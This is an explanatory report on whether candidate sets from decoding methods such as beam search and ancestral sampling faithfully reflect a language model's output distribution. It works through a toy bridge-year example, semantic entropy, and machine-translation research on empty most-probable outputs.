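# Do decoding-generated candidate sets faithfully reflect what a language model believes?

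## What is a model's belief distribution, and how does a decoder draw candidates from it?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Repeating this step produces an answer, and the same probabilities determine how likely the model was to produce any other answer. Researchers usually start with these probabilities when they want to know what a model "believes" about a question. They take the model to be sure of an answer that has nearly all the probability, and undecided if the probability is spread over several. Developers use these readings to catch likely errors, and some honesty tests compare them with what the model asserts.

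A model has too many possible answers for anyone to look at all their probabilities, so people look at a candidate set instead, which is a small collection of outputs that a decoding procedure returns for one prompt. Decoding is the step that turns the model's probabilities into text. Some procedures search for the most probable outputs. Others draw outputs at random, and minimum Bayes risk selection picks the candidate that on average most resembles outputs drawn from the model. The candidate set serves as an estimate of the model's full distribution, and that estimate can be badly off. In the example below, a model puts 60% of its probability on one answer, but a standard search returns five outputs that don't include it.

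### Tokens and complete outputs

Models read and write text in tokens, units that range from a single character to a whole word. A model's vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, including one that marks the end of the output. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains that a generated text has no preset length and that generation continues until the decoder chooses the end token. The end token is an option alongside every other token at every step, and if the decoder chooses it first, the output is empty.

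The probability of a complete output y, given a prompt x, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here yₙ is the end token, and the product includes its probability. Without that factor, the formula would give the probability that an output begins with the tokens before yₙ, and the probabilities of all outputs would not add up to one.

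Aziz and Eikema's *Harnessing LM Uncertainty for Decision Making* gives a toy example in which someone asks a model who pushed Big Bird. The token "it" has probability 0.15 at the first step. After "it", the token "was" has probability 0.25; after "it was", "Elmo" has 0.2; and after "it was Elmo", the end token has 0.7. The probability of the complete output is the product of these, 0.00525. Probabilities this small are normal, even for sensible replies.

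The output distribution assigns such a probability to every complete output for one prompt, before any decoder setting alters the probabilities. One pass of the model over a given passage is enough to compute its exact probability, as Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) do in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, a study of how readily models reproduce their training text. Computing the probability of every possible output is infeasible because there are too many. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) calculates that, in machine translation with a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 32,000 to the power of 20, or roughly 10 to the power of 90, strings of 20 tokens, the length of a short sentence. Without a length limit, the number of possible outputs is infinite.

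Reasoning models add a layer to this. They write out intermediate work, a reasoning trace, before the final answer, and many different traces can end in the same answer. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives the probability of an answer y as a sum over every possible trace z:

P(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

This differs from the probability the same model gives y when it answers without a trace. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) likewise places the relevant uncertainty in the distribution over answers, after summing over traces, rather than in the joint distribution over traces and answers. A single pass now scores only one trace with one answer, and traces, like outputs, are too numerous to enumerate, so in practice one has to estimate the sum by sampling. Users cannot always turn traces off. Anthropic keeps "adaptive thinking" always on for Claude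 Fable 5.2, lets the model determine how much of it to do, and returns an error if a user tries to disable it.

### From wordings to meanings

A language model's output distribution assigns probabilities to strings of tokens, but a question about belief concerns what those strings mean. If a model asked for the capital of France splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", the split doesn't show uncertainty about the capital, because both strings give the same answer.

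*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different wordings of one answer, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a finite amount of probability, so the probability of any one wording understates the support for the answer. Aziz and Eikema call this effect fragmentation. In their toy distribution, the most probable reply is the empty one, at 0.0085. "Elmo did it" has 0.0060 and "It was Elmo" has 0.0053, so each is less probable than the empty reply, although together they are more probable. The same splitting also occurs in a real model. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 1 13B the opening of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and restricted it to the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Three nearly identical continuations had probabilities of 0.148, 0.143 and 0.067, and the second was the exact text of the novel.

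Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed adding the wordings back together. A meaning class c is the set of all outputs that say the same thing in different words, and its probability is the sum over its members:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), over all outputs s in c

As a working definition, a model's belief in an answer is this sum, the total probability of all the ways of giving that answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general form of the same quantity. Any function that sorts outputs into a finite number of classes turns the model into a classifier, whose probability for a class is the total probability of the strings in that class. The paper estimates this total by sampling repeatedly from the unaltered model and using a second language model to reduce each reply to a short standard answer.

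Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are therefore equivalent, even though "Paris" alone is not a statement. A small model trained to recognise implication applies this test. When they labelled 300 generations by hand, its accuracy was 92.7% on one question-answering dataset and 95.5% on another, so the groups of equivalent answers contain some errors regardless of the decoder.

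A good reason to prefer the sum to any single string's probability is that a measure of belief should not change when only the prompt's wording does. In an invented clinical case from *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026), "urgent review" has probability 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. Rewording the prompt without changing the medical facts moves them to 0.20 and 0.40, so the top phrase changes but the total for urgency stays at 0.60.

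Dixon does not call the total a belief, though, and explicitly disclaims access to a model's "true belief". In the same example, a calibration step fitted on separate cases turns the 0.60 for urgent language into a probability of 0.51 that the patient's case is urgent. The 0.60 describes only the model's words, and inferring anything else from it requires further evidence. This report later considers whether the definition fits what models state and how they act. The definition is useful for judging decoders because it gives a definite number that a candidate set can be checked against.

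Semantic entropy condenses the distribution over meaning classes into one figure for how undecided the model is about content:

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x), over all meaning classes c

Semantic entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads across classes. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate it with three replies to the question about France, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the replies are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the semantic entropy is 0.94. If the second reply is instead "It's Paris", the first two share a meaning, so the semantic entropy falls to 0.33, while the entropy over strings is still 0.94.

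### The bridge example

Suppose someone asks a model what year a bridge opened, and the whole output distribution is, unusually, short enough to write down.

| Meaning class | Number of wordings | Probability of each wording | Probability of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 1934 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Empty output | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The first token is "1932" with probability 0.60, "1934" with probability 0.28, or the end token with probability 0.12. Later tokens determine the wording, such as "1932, I think" or "1932, in the spring". To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the second token fully determines the wording and that the third is always the end token. After "1932", there are ten possible second tokens, each with probability 0.10, and after "1934" there are four, each with probability 0.25.

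Under the working definition, the model believes the answer is 1932, which has more than twice the weight of 1934. But the most probable single output, called the mode, is the empty string. The four "1934" wordings come next, and every "1932" wording ranks below them. This is because 1932 has the most wordings, so its probability is split among more strings and each one gets less.

The semantic entropy is 0.917 nats. The entropy over the fifteen strings is 2.687 nats, of which about two thirds concerns nothing but phrasing.

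### Beam search

Beam search tries to find high-probability outputs without examining all of them. It builds outputs from left to right and carries a fixed number of partial outputs, the beam width, from one step to the next. *Incremental Beam Manipulation for Natural Language Generation* (2021) breaks each step into three actions:

1. Expand. Append every token in the vocabulary to every partial output in the beam.
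2. Rank. Order the results by their log-probability so far. (Logarithms turn the long product into a sum, and they leave the order unchanged.)
3. Prune. Keep as many of the top results as the beam width allows and discard the rest for good.

Beam search with a width of one is greedy search, which takes the most probable token at each step and never revises an earlier choice. Wider beams reduce the risk from early mistakes, but Wang and colleagues point out that they do not guarantee finding the most probable output, because a very probable continuation may follow an improbable first token. According to Cooper and colleagues, an output survives only if its score stays competitive at every depth.

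At step one of a beam search of width five on the bridge question, three entries have nonzero probability: "1932" at 0.60, "1934" at 0.28 and the empty output, already complete, at 0.12. The beam keeps all three. At step two, "1932" expands into ten entries of 0.06 each and "1934" into four of 0.07 each, while the empty output stays at 0.12. The beam keeps the five most probable of these fifteen entries, which are the empty output and the four "1934" wordings, and prunes all ten "1932" entries. Step three adds the end tokens and changes nothing else.

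The five surviving outputs have a covered mass (the total probability of the distinct outputs in a candidate set) of 0.40. To read a beam as a distribution, one usually renormalises it by dividing each output's probability by the covered mass. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) does this when using beams to measure uncertainty. For the bridge, this gives 70% for 1934, 30% for the empty output and nothing for 1932. The semantic entropy is then 0.611 nats, compared with the true 0.917. Anyone relying on the beam would think the model more certain than it is and would misidentify its favoured answer.

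At step one, the beam contained "1932" with the right probability, 0.60. By step two, that probability had split across ten strings, and the search lost the total because it ranks each string separately.

Other widths give other pictures of the same model:

| Beam width | Outputs returned | Covered mass | Share of 1932 | Share of 1934 | Share of empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one "1932" wording | 0.06 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
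| 2 | two "1934" wordings | 0.14 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | empty, four "1934" | 0.40 | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| 10 | empty, four "1934", five "1932" | 0.70 | 43% | 40% | 17% |
| 15 | everything | 1.00 | 60% | 28% | 12% |

A wider beam does not always give a better estimate of the model's distribution. Greedy search happens to return the right year because it commits to "1932" before the wordings split. At width two, the empty output ranks third at step one and is dropped, and the two best wordings at step two both give 1934. Only a width of fifteen recovers the distribution in this example, and no width does so for a real model, because its tail of rare phrasings is endless.

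Implementations of beam search differ in ways that papers often leave out. In *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) found two algorithms in common use under that name. In the version that much of the literature assumes, finished outputs stay in the beam, compete with unfinished ones, and may later be dropped. The search ends when every output in the beam is finished. The version in popular software libraries moves finished outputs to a separate list, fills the beam with unfinished ones, and stops once the list holds as many outputs as the beam. With the same summarisation model on one set of news articles, the library version scored 34.4 on a measure of overlap with human-written summaries, greedy search scored 34.3, and the version from the literature scored 33.1.

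For the bridge, both versions return the same five outputs. In the library version, one "1932" wording enters the beam at step two, but the four "1934" wordings finish ahead of it and fill the list. Stahlberg and Byrne's algorithm needs only one output and stops earlier, when the top-ranked entry is complete. Here that happens at step two, and the algorithm returns the empty output.

Many implementations also change the ranking score. Each further token multiplies an output's probability by a number below one, which puts long outputs at a disadvantage. Length normalisation offsets this by dividing the log-probability by the length. Hugging Face's *Generation* page, part of the documentation for a widely used library, describes a version in which the user chooses an exponent to apply to the length before the division. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, mention that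 the beam search in vLLM, a program for running language models, also applies length normalisation.

The normalised score is no longer the log-probability of anything, and Stahlberg and Byrne regard normalisation as a heuristic with no justification in probability theory. Suppose the search on the bridge question ranks by log-probability per token at every step. At step two the empty output scores −2.12 for its single token, each "1934" wording −1.33 and each "1932" wording −1.41. The empty output now comes last, so the five places go to the four "1934" wordings and one "1932" wording. Renormalising their actual probabilities gives 82% for 1934 and 18% for 1932. The empty output is excluded even though the model gave it 12%, and 1934 still ranks above 1932, the reverse of the model's own order. Dividing by length does not correct for an answer's probability being split over its wordings,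 at least when the wordings are equally long.

### Ancestral sampling

Ancestral sampling, also called multinomial sampling at temperature 1, builds a candidate one token at a time. At each step the decoder draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, without any ranking, and appends it. It repeats this until it draws the end token. Each new sample starts again from the prompt, independently of earlier samples.

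By the product formula, the chance of drawing a particular complete output equals its probability in the output distribution. The chance of drawing any member of a meaning class is therefore the class's total probability, however many wordings it contains. On the bridge question, the first draw in each sample selects 1932, 1934 or an empty output with probabilities 0.60, 0.28 and 0.12, and later draws affect only the phrasing. Ten samples contain on average six answers of 1932, 2.8 of 1934 and 1.2 empty outputs, but the counts vary between sets, and one set might have seven, two and one. A sampled set can contain the same string more than once, whereas a beam never holds duplicates.

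Three common settings alter the token probabilities before each draw, and with any of them in force the procedure is no longer ancestral sampling.

- Temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so that values below 1 favour the likeliest tokens.
- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales in the same way.

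According to Aziz and Eikema, samples from the plain procedure agree with the probabilities that the model assigns explicitly, but samples taken with temperature or top-k do not. How much they differ depends on the setting. At temperature 0.5, the first-token probabilities on the bridge question become 80% for 1932, 17% for 1934 and 3% for an empty output. Top-p at 0.85 removes the end token from the first step, which puts 1932 at 68% and makes an empty output impossible.

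Zenn and Geiping stress that sharpening token by token is generally different from sharpening the distribution over whole outputs, and in the bridge example the two have opposite effects on the leading answer, 1932. Temperature 0.5 squares the token probabilities and rescales them, which strengthens 1932 because it acts on the year's probability before that is divided among different wordings. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the fifteen complete outputs instead lowers 1932 from 60% to 51% and raises the empty output from 12% to 21%, because 1932's probability is already split among its wordings.

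Users can depart from ancestral sampling without noticing. In the Hugging Face library, top-k is 50 unless the model's configuration sets another value, so a user who turns on sampling and changes nothing else may well be drawing from a truncated distribution. If a paper says only "we sampled ten answers", readers can't tell whether this happened. Some hosted models give users little control over these settings. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, users of that model must leave temperature at 1.0 or unset and top-p at 0.99 or unset, and cannot use top-k. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells users to omit all three. These restrictions prevent accidental sharpening, but a top-p of 0.99, if set, still trims up to a hundredth of the probability at each token.

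### Bias and variance

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at an unknown quantity. Here the data are the candidate set, and the unknown quantity might be the probability of a meaning class or the semantic entropy. Bias is the average guess over many repetitions of the procedure minus the true value. Variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average, so it measures how much the guess depends on which candidates happen to be drawn. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias.

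The true probability of 1932 is 0.60, and we can estimate it by the share of 1932 among ten ancestral samples. That share averages 0.60, so the estimator is unbiased. Its variance is 0.60 × 0.40 / 10 = 0.024, so a single set of ten typically misses by about 0.15. Fadeeva and colleagues use the general result that the estimate from M samples is unbiased and has the variance of a single draw divided by M. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many samples.

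A beam search of width five estimates the same quantity as 0 on every run, because the search is deterministic. Its variance is therefore zero and its bias is −0.60, so its mean squared error is 0.36, fifteen times that of the ten-sample estimate. Repeating the search does not reduce this error, and the perfect agreement between runs could easily be mistaken for reliability.

The bridge example is hard for beam search because the most probable answer has the most wordings and the five outputs cover only 0.40 of the probability. If each answer had only one wording, a beam of width three would have returned the exact distribution, while the error from ten samples would have been as large as before.

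## What is a translation model's most probable output, and how typical is it?

The mode in the bridge example was the empty string, and real translation systems turned out to behave the same way. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers in neural machine translation worked out their models' most probable outputs and how much probability those outputs had. A translation model's prompt is a source sentence, so each source sentence has its own output distribution and mode.

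### The beam search curse

The problem first appeared in ordinary beam search. In the statistical systems that preceded neural ones, a wider beam usually gave better translations, with diminishing returns. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reported that neural systems did not follow this pattern. The best beam width ranged from 4 for Czech-to-English to about 30 for English-to-Romanian, and wider beams reduced quality, mainly because the translations got shorter. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) gave the effect its name.

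Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, gives an example in which a model assigns the worse of two translations a higher probability. The source sentence is "Her husband is a former Tory councillor." Greedy search produces a German translation that mentions the councillor's party. A wide beam finds a shorter one, "Ihr Mann ist ein ehemaliger Stadtrat", which omits the party but is more probable under the model. Stahlberg distinguishes search errors, where the decoder misses the most probable output, from model errors, where the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. Here greedy search makes a search error that results in a better translation. Stahlberg describes using narrow beams to offset model errors as fighting fire with fire.

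Wide beams lower translation quality by returning copies of the source sentence as well as short outputs. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, traced the copies to faulty training data. In two standard datasets, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the "translations" were largely copies of the source. A copy begins with an improbable token, so a narrow beam drops it. After about three copied tokens, though, the model is almost certain to continue the copy, so a beam wide enough to keep the first token finds a very probable copy. In their English–French system, copies made up 2.6% of outputs with greedy search and 3.5% with a beam width of 20. When Ott and colleagues replaced 1% of the translations in a copy-free training set with copies, quality at width 20 fell by 3.3 BLEU points. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the words and short phrases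 it shares with a human reference translation, and penalises output that is too short. With clean training data, quality improved as the beam widened.

The beam search curse has changed form in later systems. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) found that wider beams more often returned text in the wrong language in a multilingual model. *Salute the Classic* (2024) found that wider beams raised BLEU in a large language model adapted to translate German into English, and made little difference to a score for meaning. Zenn and Geiping find that, across current language models, the link between an output's probability and its correctness depends on the task, the model and the decoder.

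### Finding the true mode

A beam of any width can miss the mode, so none of this established what the mode was. Stahlberg and Byrne settled the question in 2019 with an exact search, which works as follows:

1. Run beam search and take the probability of its best complete output as a lower bound on the mode's probability.
2. Extend partial outputs depth first, which means following one to its end before going back to try another. At each step, try the end token first.
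3. Discard any partial output whose probability is below the bound.
4. On reaching a complete output more probable than the bound, raise the bound to that output's probability.
5. When no partial output remains, return the output that set the bound.

Step 3 makes the search feasible and never discards the mode. Each added token lowers an output's probability, so if a partial output is already below the bound, all its completions are too.

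Suppose beam search on the bridge question has returned a "1934" wording, which sets the bound at 0.07. Exact search tries the end token first and finds the empty output, whose probability of 0.12 becomes the new bound. It then extends "1932", since 0.60 is above the bound, but each of the ten continuations has a probability of only 0.06 after the second token, so the search discards them all. It also discards the continuations of "1934", which are at 0.07. No candidates remain, so the empty output must be the mode.

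This procedure still visits every possible output in the worst case, but in practice it is usable, though slow. In *Digging Errors in NMT*, Yan, Meng and colleagues (2021) report that it took 8,064 seconds for a hundred sentences, compared with 453 seconds for beam search.

Stahlberg and Byrne ran the search on all 2,169 sentences of a standard English–German news test, using a Transformer of the usual size for the time:

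| Search | BLEU | Output length relative to reference | Sentences where the search missed the mode | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search scored well because it usually failed to find the most probable output, its nominal goal. Widening the beam to 100 made decoding ten times slower, and the search still missed the most probable output for 53.6% of sentences.

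A beam of ten never returned the empty output, even though it was often the most probable, because the beam drops it at the first step. The end token is very improbable there, and ten other tokens easily outrank it. Full translations start out far more probable and lose probability with every token, but by the time they fall below the empty output, the beam has already dropped it.

Other architectures also had this problem. The mode was empty for 47.7% of sentences with a recurrent network, 41.2% with a convolutional network, and 25.8% with a larger, highly tuned Transformer. Empty modes were much more common for long sentences. In the main model, the mode was empty for almost every source sentence longer than 40 tokens.

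Stahlberg and Byrne also tried requiring outputs to be at least a quarter of the source length. Many modes were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source, so the empty output was the extreme case of a general bias towards short outputs. On a subset of the sentences, they then fixed the length to that of the beam search output. Exact search and beam search both scored 37.0 BLEU on these sentences. Beam search evidently gets close enough to the most probable output of a given length that the difference doesn't affect quality.

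### How much probability the mode has

Exact search finds the model's most probable output, but even that output can have very little probability. Yan and colleagues extended the search to return the ten most probable outputs, and they print all ten for one English sentence, a question about whether two sets of lights so close together are intentional or a silly error. The empty output ranks first, with a log-probability of −9.04. If the logarithm is natural, that is a probability of 0.012%, so ancestral sampling would produce an empty output about once in 8,400 draws.

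The other nine outputs are in German. Two translate only the first half of the sentence. The other seven are near-identical translations of the whole sentence, and their combined probability is about 0.016%, which is more than that of the empty output. All ten outputs together account for 0.03% of the total probability. No output further down the list is more probable than the tenth, so reaching half the total probability would take more than 44,000 additional outputs.

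The mode has a probability of only 0.012%, so the distribution must be very spread out. Its entropy over strings is at least 9.04 nats, compared with 2.687 for the bridge. We can't infer anything similar about the other 99.99% from the fact that the mode is empty.

This is one sentence from one model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, measured the spread on a larger scale. ("MAP decoding" is the usual name for trying to output the mode.) They trained Transformers to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, in both directions. For each source sentence they drew 1,000 ancestral samples. Some sentences came from a part of the training data that they had held back, and others from separate test sets. For Nepali and Sinhala, the test sets lay outside the domain of the training data and the models had little data to learn from. The German test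 set was news, like much of its training data. The ranges below are across translation directions:

| | Held-back training data, all languages | German test set | Nepali and Sinhala test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average covered mass of the samples | 16.4–57.8% | 6.9–9.1% | 0.2–0.9% |
| Sentences whose beam search output appears among the samples | 54.3–92.2% | 44.3–49.3% | 4.8–8.4% |
| Sentences for which all 1,000 samples differ | 3.3–37.0% | 41.5–46.7% | 52.1–87.3% |

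An output with a probability of 0.3% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 draws. If the beam search output doesn't appear in those draws, its probability is very likely below 0.3%. It was absent for more than nine in ten sentences in the Nepali and Sinhala test sets. Users of such a system would see translations that the model would hardly ever generate when sampling.

The empty output was rarer still. Depending on the translation direction, it appeared at least once in the samples for 7.2% to 29.1% of the held-back sentences and 2.8% to 33.3% of the test sentences. For the sentences where it appeared, it made up an average of 1.2 in every 1,000 samples. If that average holds for every direction, empty outputs made up about 3 to 40 of every 100,000 samples across all test sentences. This range includes the 12 in 100,000 from Yan and colleagues' example.

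Eikema and Aziz did not run exact search, so they could only presume that the empty output was often the mode of their models. They also trained without label smoothing, a common adjustment that moves some probability from the observed token to all the others. Label smoothing affects how often the mode is empty. Their figures do not show how much probability the empty output had in Stahlberg and Byrne's models.

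Eikema and Aziz counted strings without grouping them by meaning, so a thousand different samples might still express the same meaning. Low coverage of the probability mass alone doesn't show that the model was uncertain about content.

### Typicality

The most probable outcome can be unlike almost all the outcomes that occur. Suppose a coin that lands heads 80% of the time is tossed 50 times. The most probable sequence is fifty heads, since heads is more likely on every toss. Its probability is 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000. Any particular sequence with 40 heads and 10 tails is about a million times less probable, because each tail in place of a head divides the probability by four. But there are roughly ten billion such sequences, and their total probability is 14%. The number of heads is between 35 and 45 about 95% of the time, so the most probable sequence gives a misleading picture of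 how often the coin lands tails.

In information theory, an outcome is typical if its negative log-probability is close to the entropy of the distribution. For the 50 tosses, the entropy is 25.0 nats. A sequence with 40 heads has a negative log-probability of 25.0, so it is typical, while fifty heads has one of 11.2, so it is not. As the number of tosses grows, the chance that a draw is typical approaches one. This result does not carry over to translation as a theorem, because the tokens of a translation, unlike coin tosses, depend on each other, but Eikema and Aziz point to typicality as the related idea.

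Ott and colleagues chose ten words of the target language and replaced each occurrence in the training data with one of two variants, picked at random at a fixed rate. They then trained a new translation model and counted the variants in its output. Samples closely matched the rate in the data, whatever that rate was, but beam search overused the more common variant. Inferring the model's beliefs about word choice from beam search output therefore makes a moderate preference look like a strong one.

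The same thing happened with ordinary words. In samples from Ott and colleagues' English–French model, word frequencies roughly matched those of human translations, except for extremely rare words. Beam search used frequent words too much and rarer ones too little. Like the run of heads, its outputs consisted mostly of high-probability tokens. Only 20% of its tokens had a probability below 0.7, while tokens in samples and human translations had much lower probabilities.

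Eikema and Aziz compared samples, beam search outputs and human references on the held-out data. Samples were reasonably close to the references in average length, while beam search outputs were shorter in almost every translation direction. They also compared how well each group matched the training data in its counts of single words, adjacent pairs and ordered pairs with gaps. The references usually matched best, followed by the samples, which were often close behind. Beam search outputs matched least well in nearly every comparison.

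Samples can resemble the model's distribution and still be poor translations. On the English–German test set, a single sample averaged 20.5 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a reference, while beam search scored 34.9. A sample can include improbable tokens, and one bad token can spoil a sentence. Eikema and Aziz therefore use samples to learn about the distribution, and choose the final translation by minimum Bayes risk decoding.

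A translation model's most probable output, or mode, can still be one that almost never occurs when sampling from the model. A short mode therefore does not imply that the model underestimates length on average. Claims about what a model tends to output, or what it believes, need evidence from the whole distribution.

### Is an empty mode a model error?

Stahlberg and Byrne thought their result revealed a "massive failure" of the models to account for adequacy, which is how well a translation conveys the meaning of the source. A competent translator never translates a sentence as nothing, so a good model should rank the empty string below every correct translation. Theirs ranked it first for half the test set. On this view, it doesn't matter that the empty output is rare, because the ranking is wrong however small the probabilities are.

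Typicality does not answer this objection. It explains why a mode would be unusual, perhaps blander or more predictable than most translations, but not why it would be empty. In the coin example, the most probable sequence, fifty heads, still contains fifty tosses. An empty mode is also not inevitable in a translation model. Yan and colleagues found one for 64.7% of sentences with a standard English–German Transformer, for 34.9% without label smoothing, and for 0.93% after they added machine translations of the training sentences to the data. BLEU under beam search stayed between 26.8 and 28.1 throughout, so the usual evaluation score barely reflected the change.

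Yan and colleagues found a ranking problem beyond the empty output. For each sentence, they compared the model's ranking of its ten most probable outputs with a quality ranking from an automatic metric trained to predict human ratings. For standard Transformers, the model's ranking was about as good as a random one. When they used 200 random samples instead of the top ten, the model's ranking was clearly better than random. They conjecture that models can roughly tell good translations from bad ones but can't make the fine distinctions needed to rank the outputs at the very top of the list.

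Eikema and Aziz reply that a bad mode is a reason not to seek the mode, but is little evidence of a problem with the model or its training. An argument from Ott and colleagues supports them. Suppose that 1% of the training data consists of source sentences copied in place of translations, and that a sentence has so many good translations that none has a probability as high as 1%. A model that reproduced the data perfectly would then have a copy as its mode, so a bad mode alone doesn't show that a model has learned its data badly.

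Ott and colleagues also found direct evidence of a model error, though, by looking at the whole distribution. They used BLEU to measure how similar two independent translations of the same sentence are. For English to French, two human translations scored 44.5 against each other on average, while two samples from the model scored 28.6. For English to German, the figures were 32.1 and 24.2. The models therefore spread their probability over a wider range of translations than human translators produce. This lowers the probability of each good translation, which makes it easier for a copy or an empty string to be the most probable output.

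*The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode* (Eikema, 2024) takes a middle position. It accepts that models can have adequate modes, as grammar-correction models do, but argues that we should not expect them when a model has to handle inputs unlike any it has seen.

Stahlberg and Byrne rightly call it an error when a model ranks an empty string above every correct translation. How much the error matters depends on what the model is used for. In Yan and colleagues' example, the empty output has 0.012% of the probability, so an estimate of the model's belief that ignored it would be off by about one part in 8,000. But a decoder that found the mode would return an empty string.

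## Why is the most probable output so often empty, and does this hold for large language models?

The empty string can outrank every full answer because the model gives the end token too much probability at the first step, or because it gives each full answer too little. Researchers' explanations each address one of these two causes, so several can be true of the same model.

### Step-by-step probabilities

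A partial output can only lose probability as it grows, because translation models normalise the probabilities of the possible next tokens to add up to one at every step. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) cites earlier researchers who attribute the bias towards short outputs to this normalisation or to the training objective.

Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't prevent a model from making the end token almost impossible at the first step. If no training example is empty, training should push the model towards exactly that. Shi and colleagues removed every pair with an empty side from their English–German data, and their models still ranked the empty translation first for about half of 200 test sentences. (They used a beam of width 512 instead of exact search, so their rates are approximate.)

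### Label smoothing and the shared end token

Label smoothing during training also puts long outputs at a disadvantage. Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, worked out by how much. If a token's true probability is q, a model that fits the smoothed data perfectly gives it

p = (1 − α) q + α / V

where V is the size of the vocabulary and α is the strength of the smoothing, usually 0.1. For any likely token the second term is negligible, so smoothing multiplies its probability by about 0.9. Over 40 tokens, this makes a translation almost 70 times less probable. The empty output has only one factor, which cannot fall below α / V, or about 3 in a million for a vocabulary of 32,000. A translation of more than 121 tokens is less probable than that even if the model is as certain as smoothing allows about every token.

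Shi and colleagues trained models with and without smoothing. From English to German, smoothing raised the rate of empty translations from 42.5% to 52.5%. From German to English, it did so even though it slightly lowered the empty output's probability, because it lowered the probability of good translations more. The log-probability of the human translation averaged −0.40 per token without smoothing and −0.51 with it. A translation of 20 tokens therefore scores about −8.0 without smoothing, ahead of the empty output at −8.9. With smoothing it scores −10.2 and the empty output −9.4, so the empty output wins. But even without smoothing, the empty output overtakes the average human translation at about 23 tokens. (The model's own best translation is more probable than the human one, so the mode becomes empty somewhat later than this.)

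Liang and colleagues tried to undo the effect of smoothing during decoding by subtracting a small threshold from every token's probability. For English-to-Chinese translation with a beam of 200, the threshold that exactly offsets smoothing raised BLEU by 0.3. A threshold a thousand times larger raised it by 2.8, so most of the recoverable loss came from something other than smoothing.

Shi and colleagues found that the end token itself also helps make empty outputs probable. In their German–English model without smoothing, the end token had an average log-probability of −8.9 at the first step, while the least likely word had −27.5. The end token never occurs there in the training data, so it should have been among the least likely options. They suggest that this happens because the model uses the same end token for outputs of every length, so when the right length is hard to predict, it also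 gives some probability to lengths that never occur, including zero.

To test this, they removed training pairs whose target length was unusual for the source length. Keeping the most common 75% of target lengths reduced empty translations from 42.5% to 20.0%, and keeping the most common 50% reduced them to 1.0%. They also trained models with a different end token for each output length, which cut the rate from 52.5% to 2.5% in one direction and 2.0% in the other. With the wide beam, those models were still biased towards short outputs, which were only 0.74 and 0.86 times as long as the human translations.

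### Noise in the training data

Label smoothing and the shared end token both come from how people build and train models. In *MAP's Not Dead Yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode if its training data contain a little noise.

Suppose that an input has N equally good outputs. In a fraction ε of the training examples, one of ten bad outputs, chosen at random, replaces the good one. A model that fits these data perfectly gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad output ε/10. A good output is the mode as long as

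ε / (1 − ε) < 10 / N

For a simple sentence with 20 good translations, the right-hand side is 1/2, so a good translation is the mode if the noise rate is below one third. For the abstract of a scientific paper, Yoshida and colleagues suppose there are 2^100 good versions, so the right-hand side is about 8 × 10^−30. If one example in a billion is bad, each bad output has a probability of 10^−10 and each good abstract has a probability of about 8 × 10^−31. Every bad output is about 10^20 times more probable than any good one, but ancestral sampling from the same model would produce a bad abstract only once in a billion draws.

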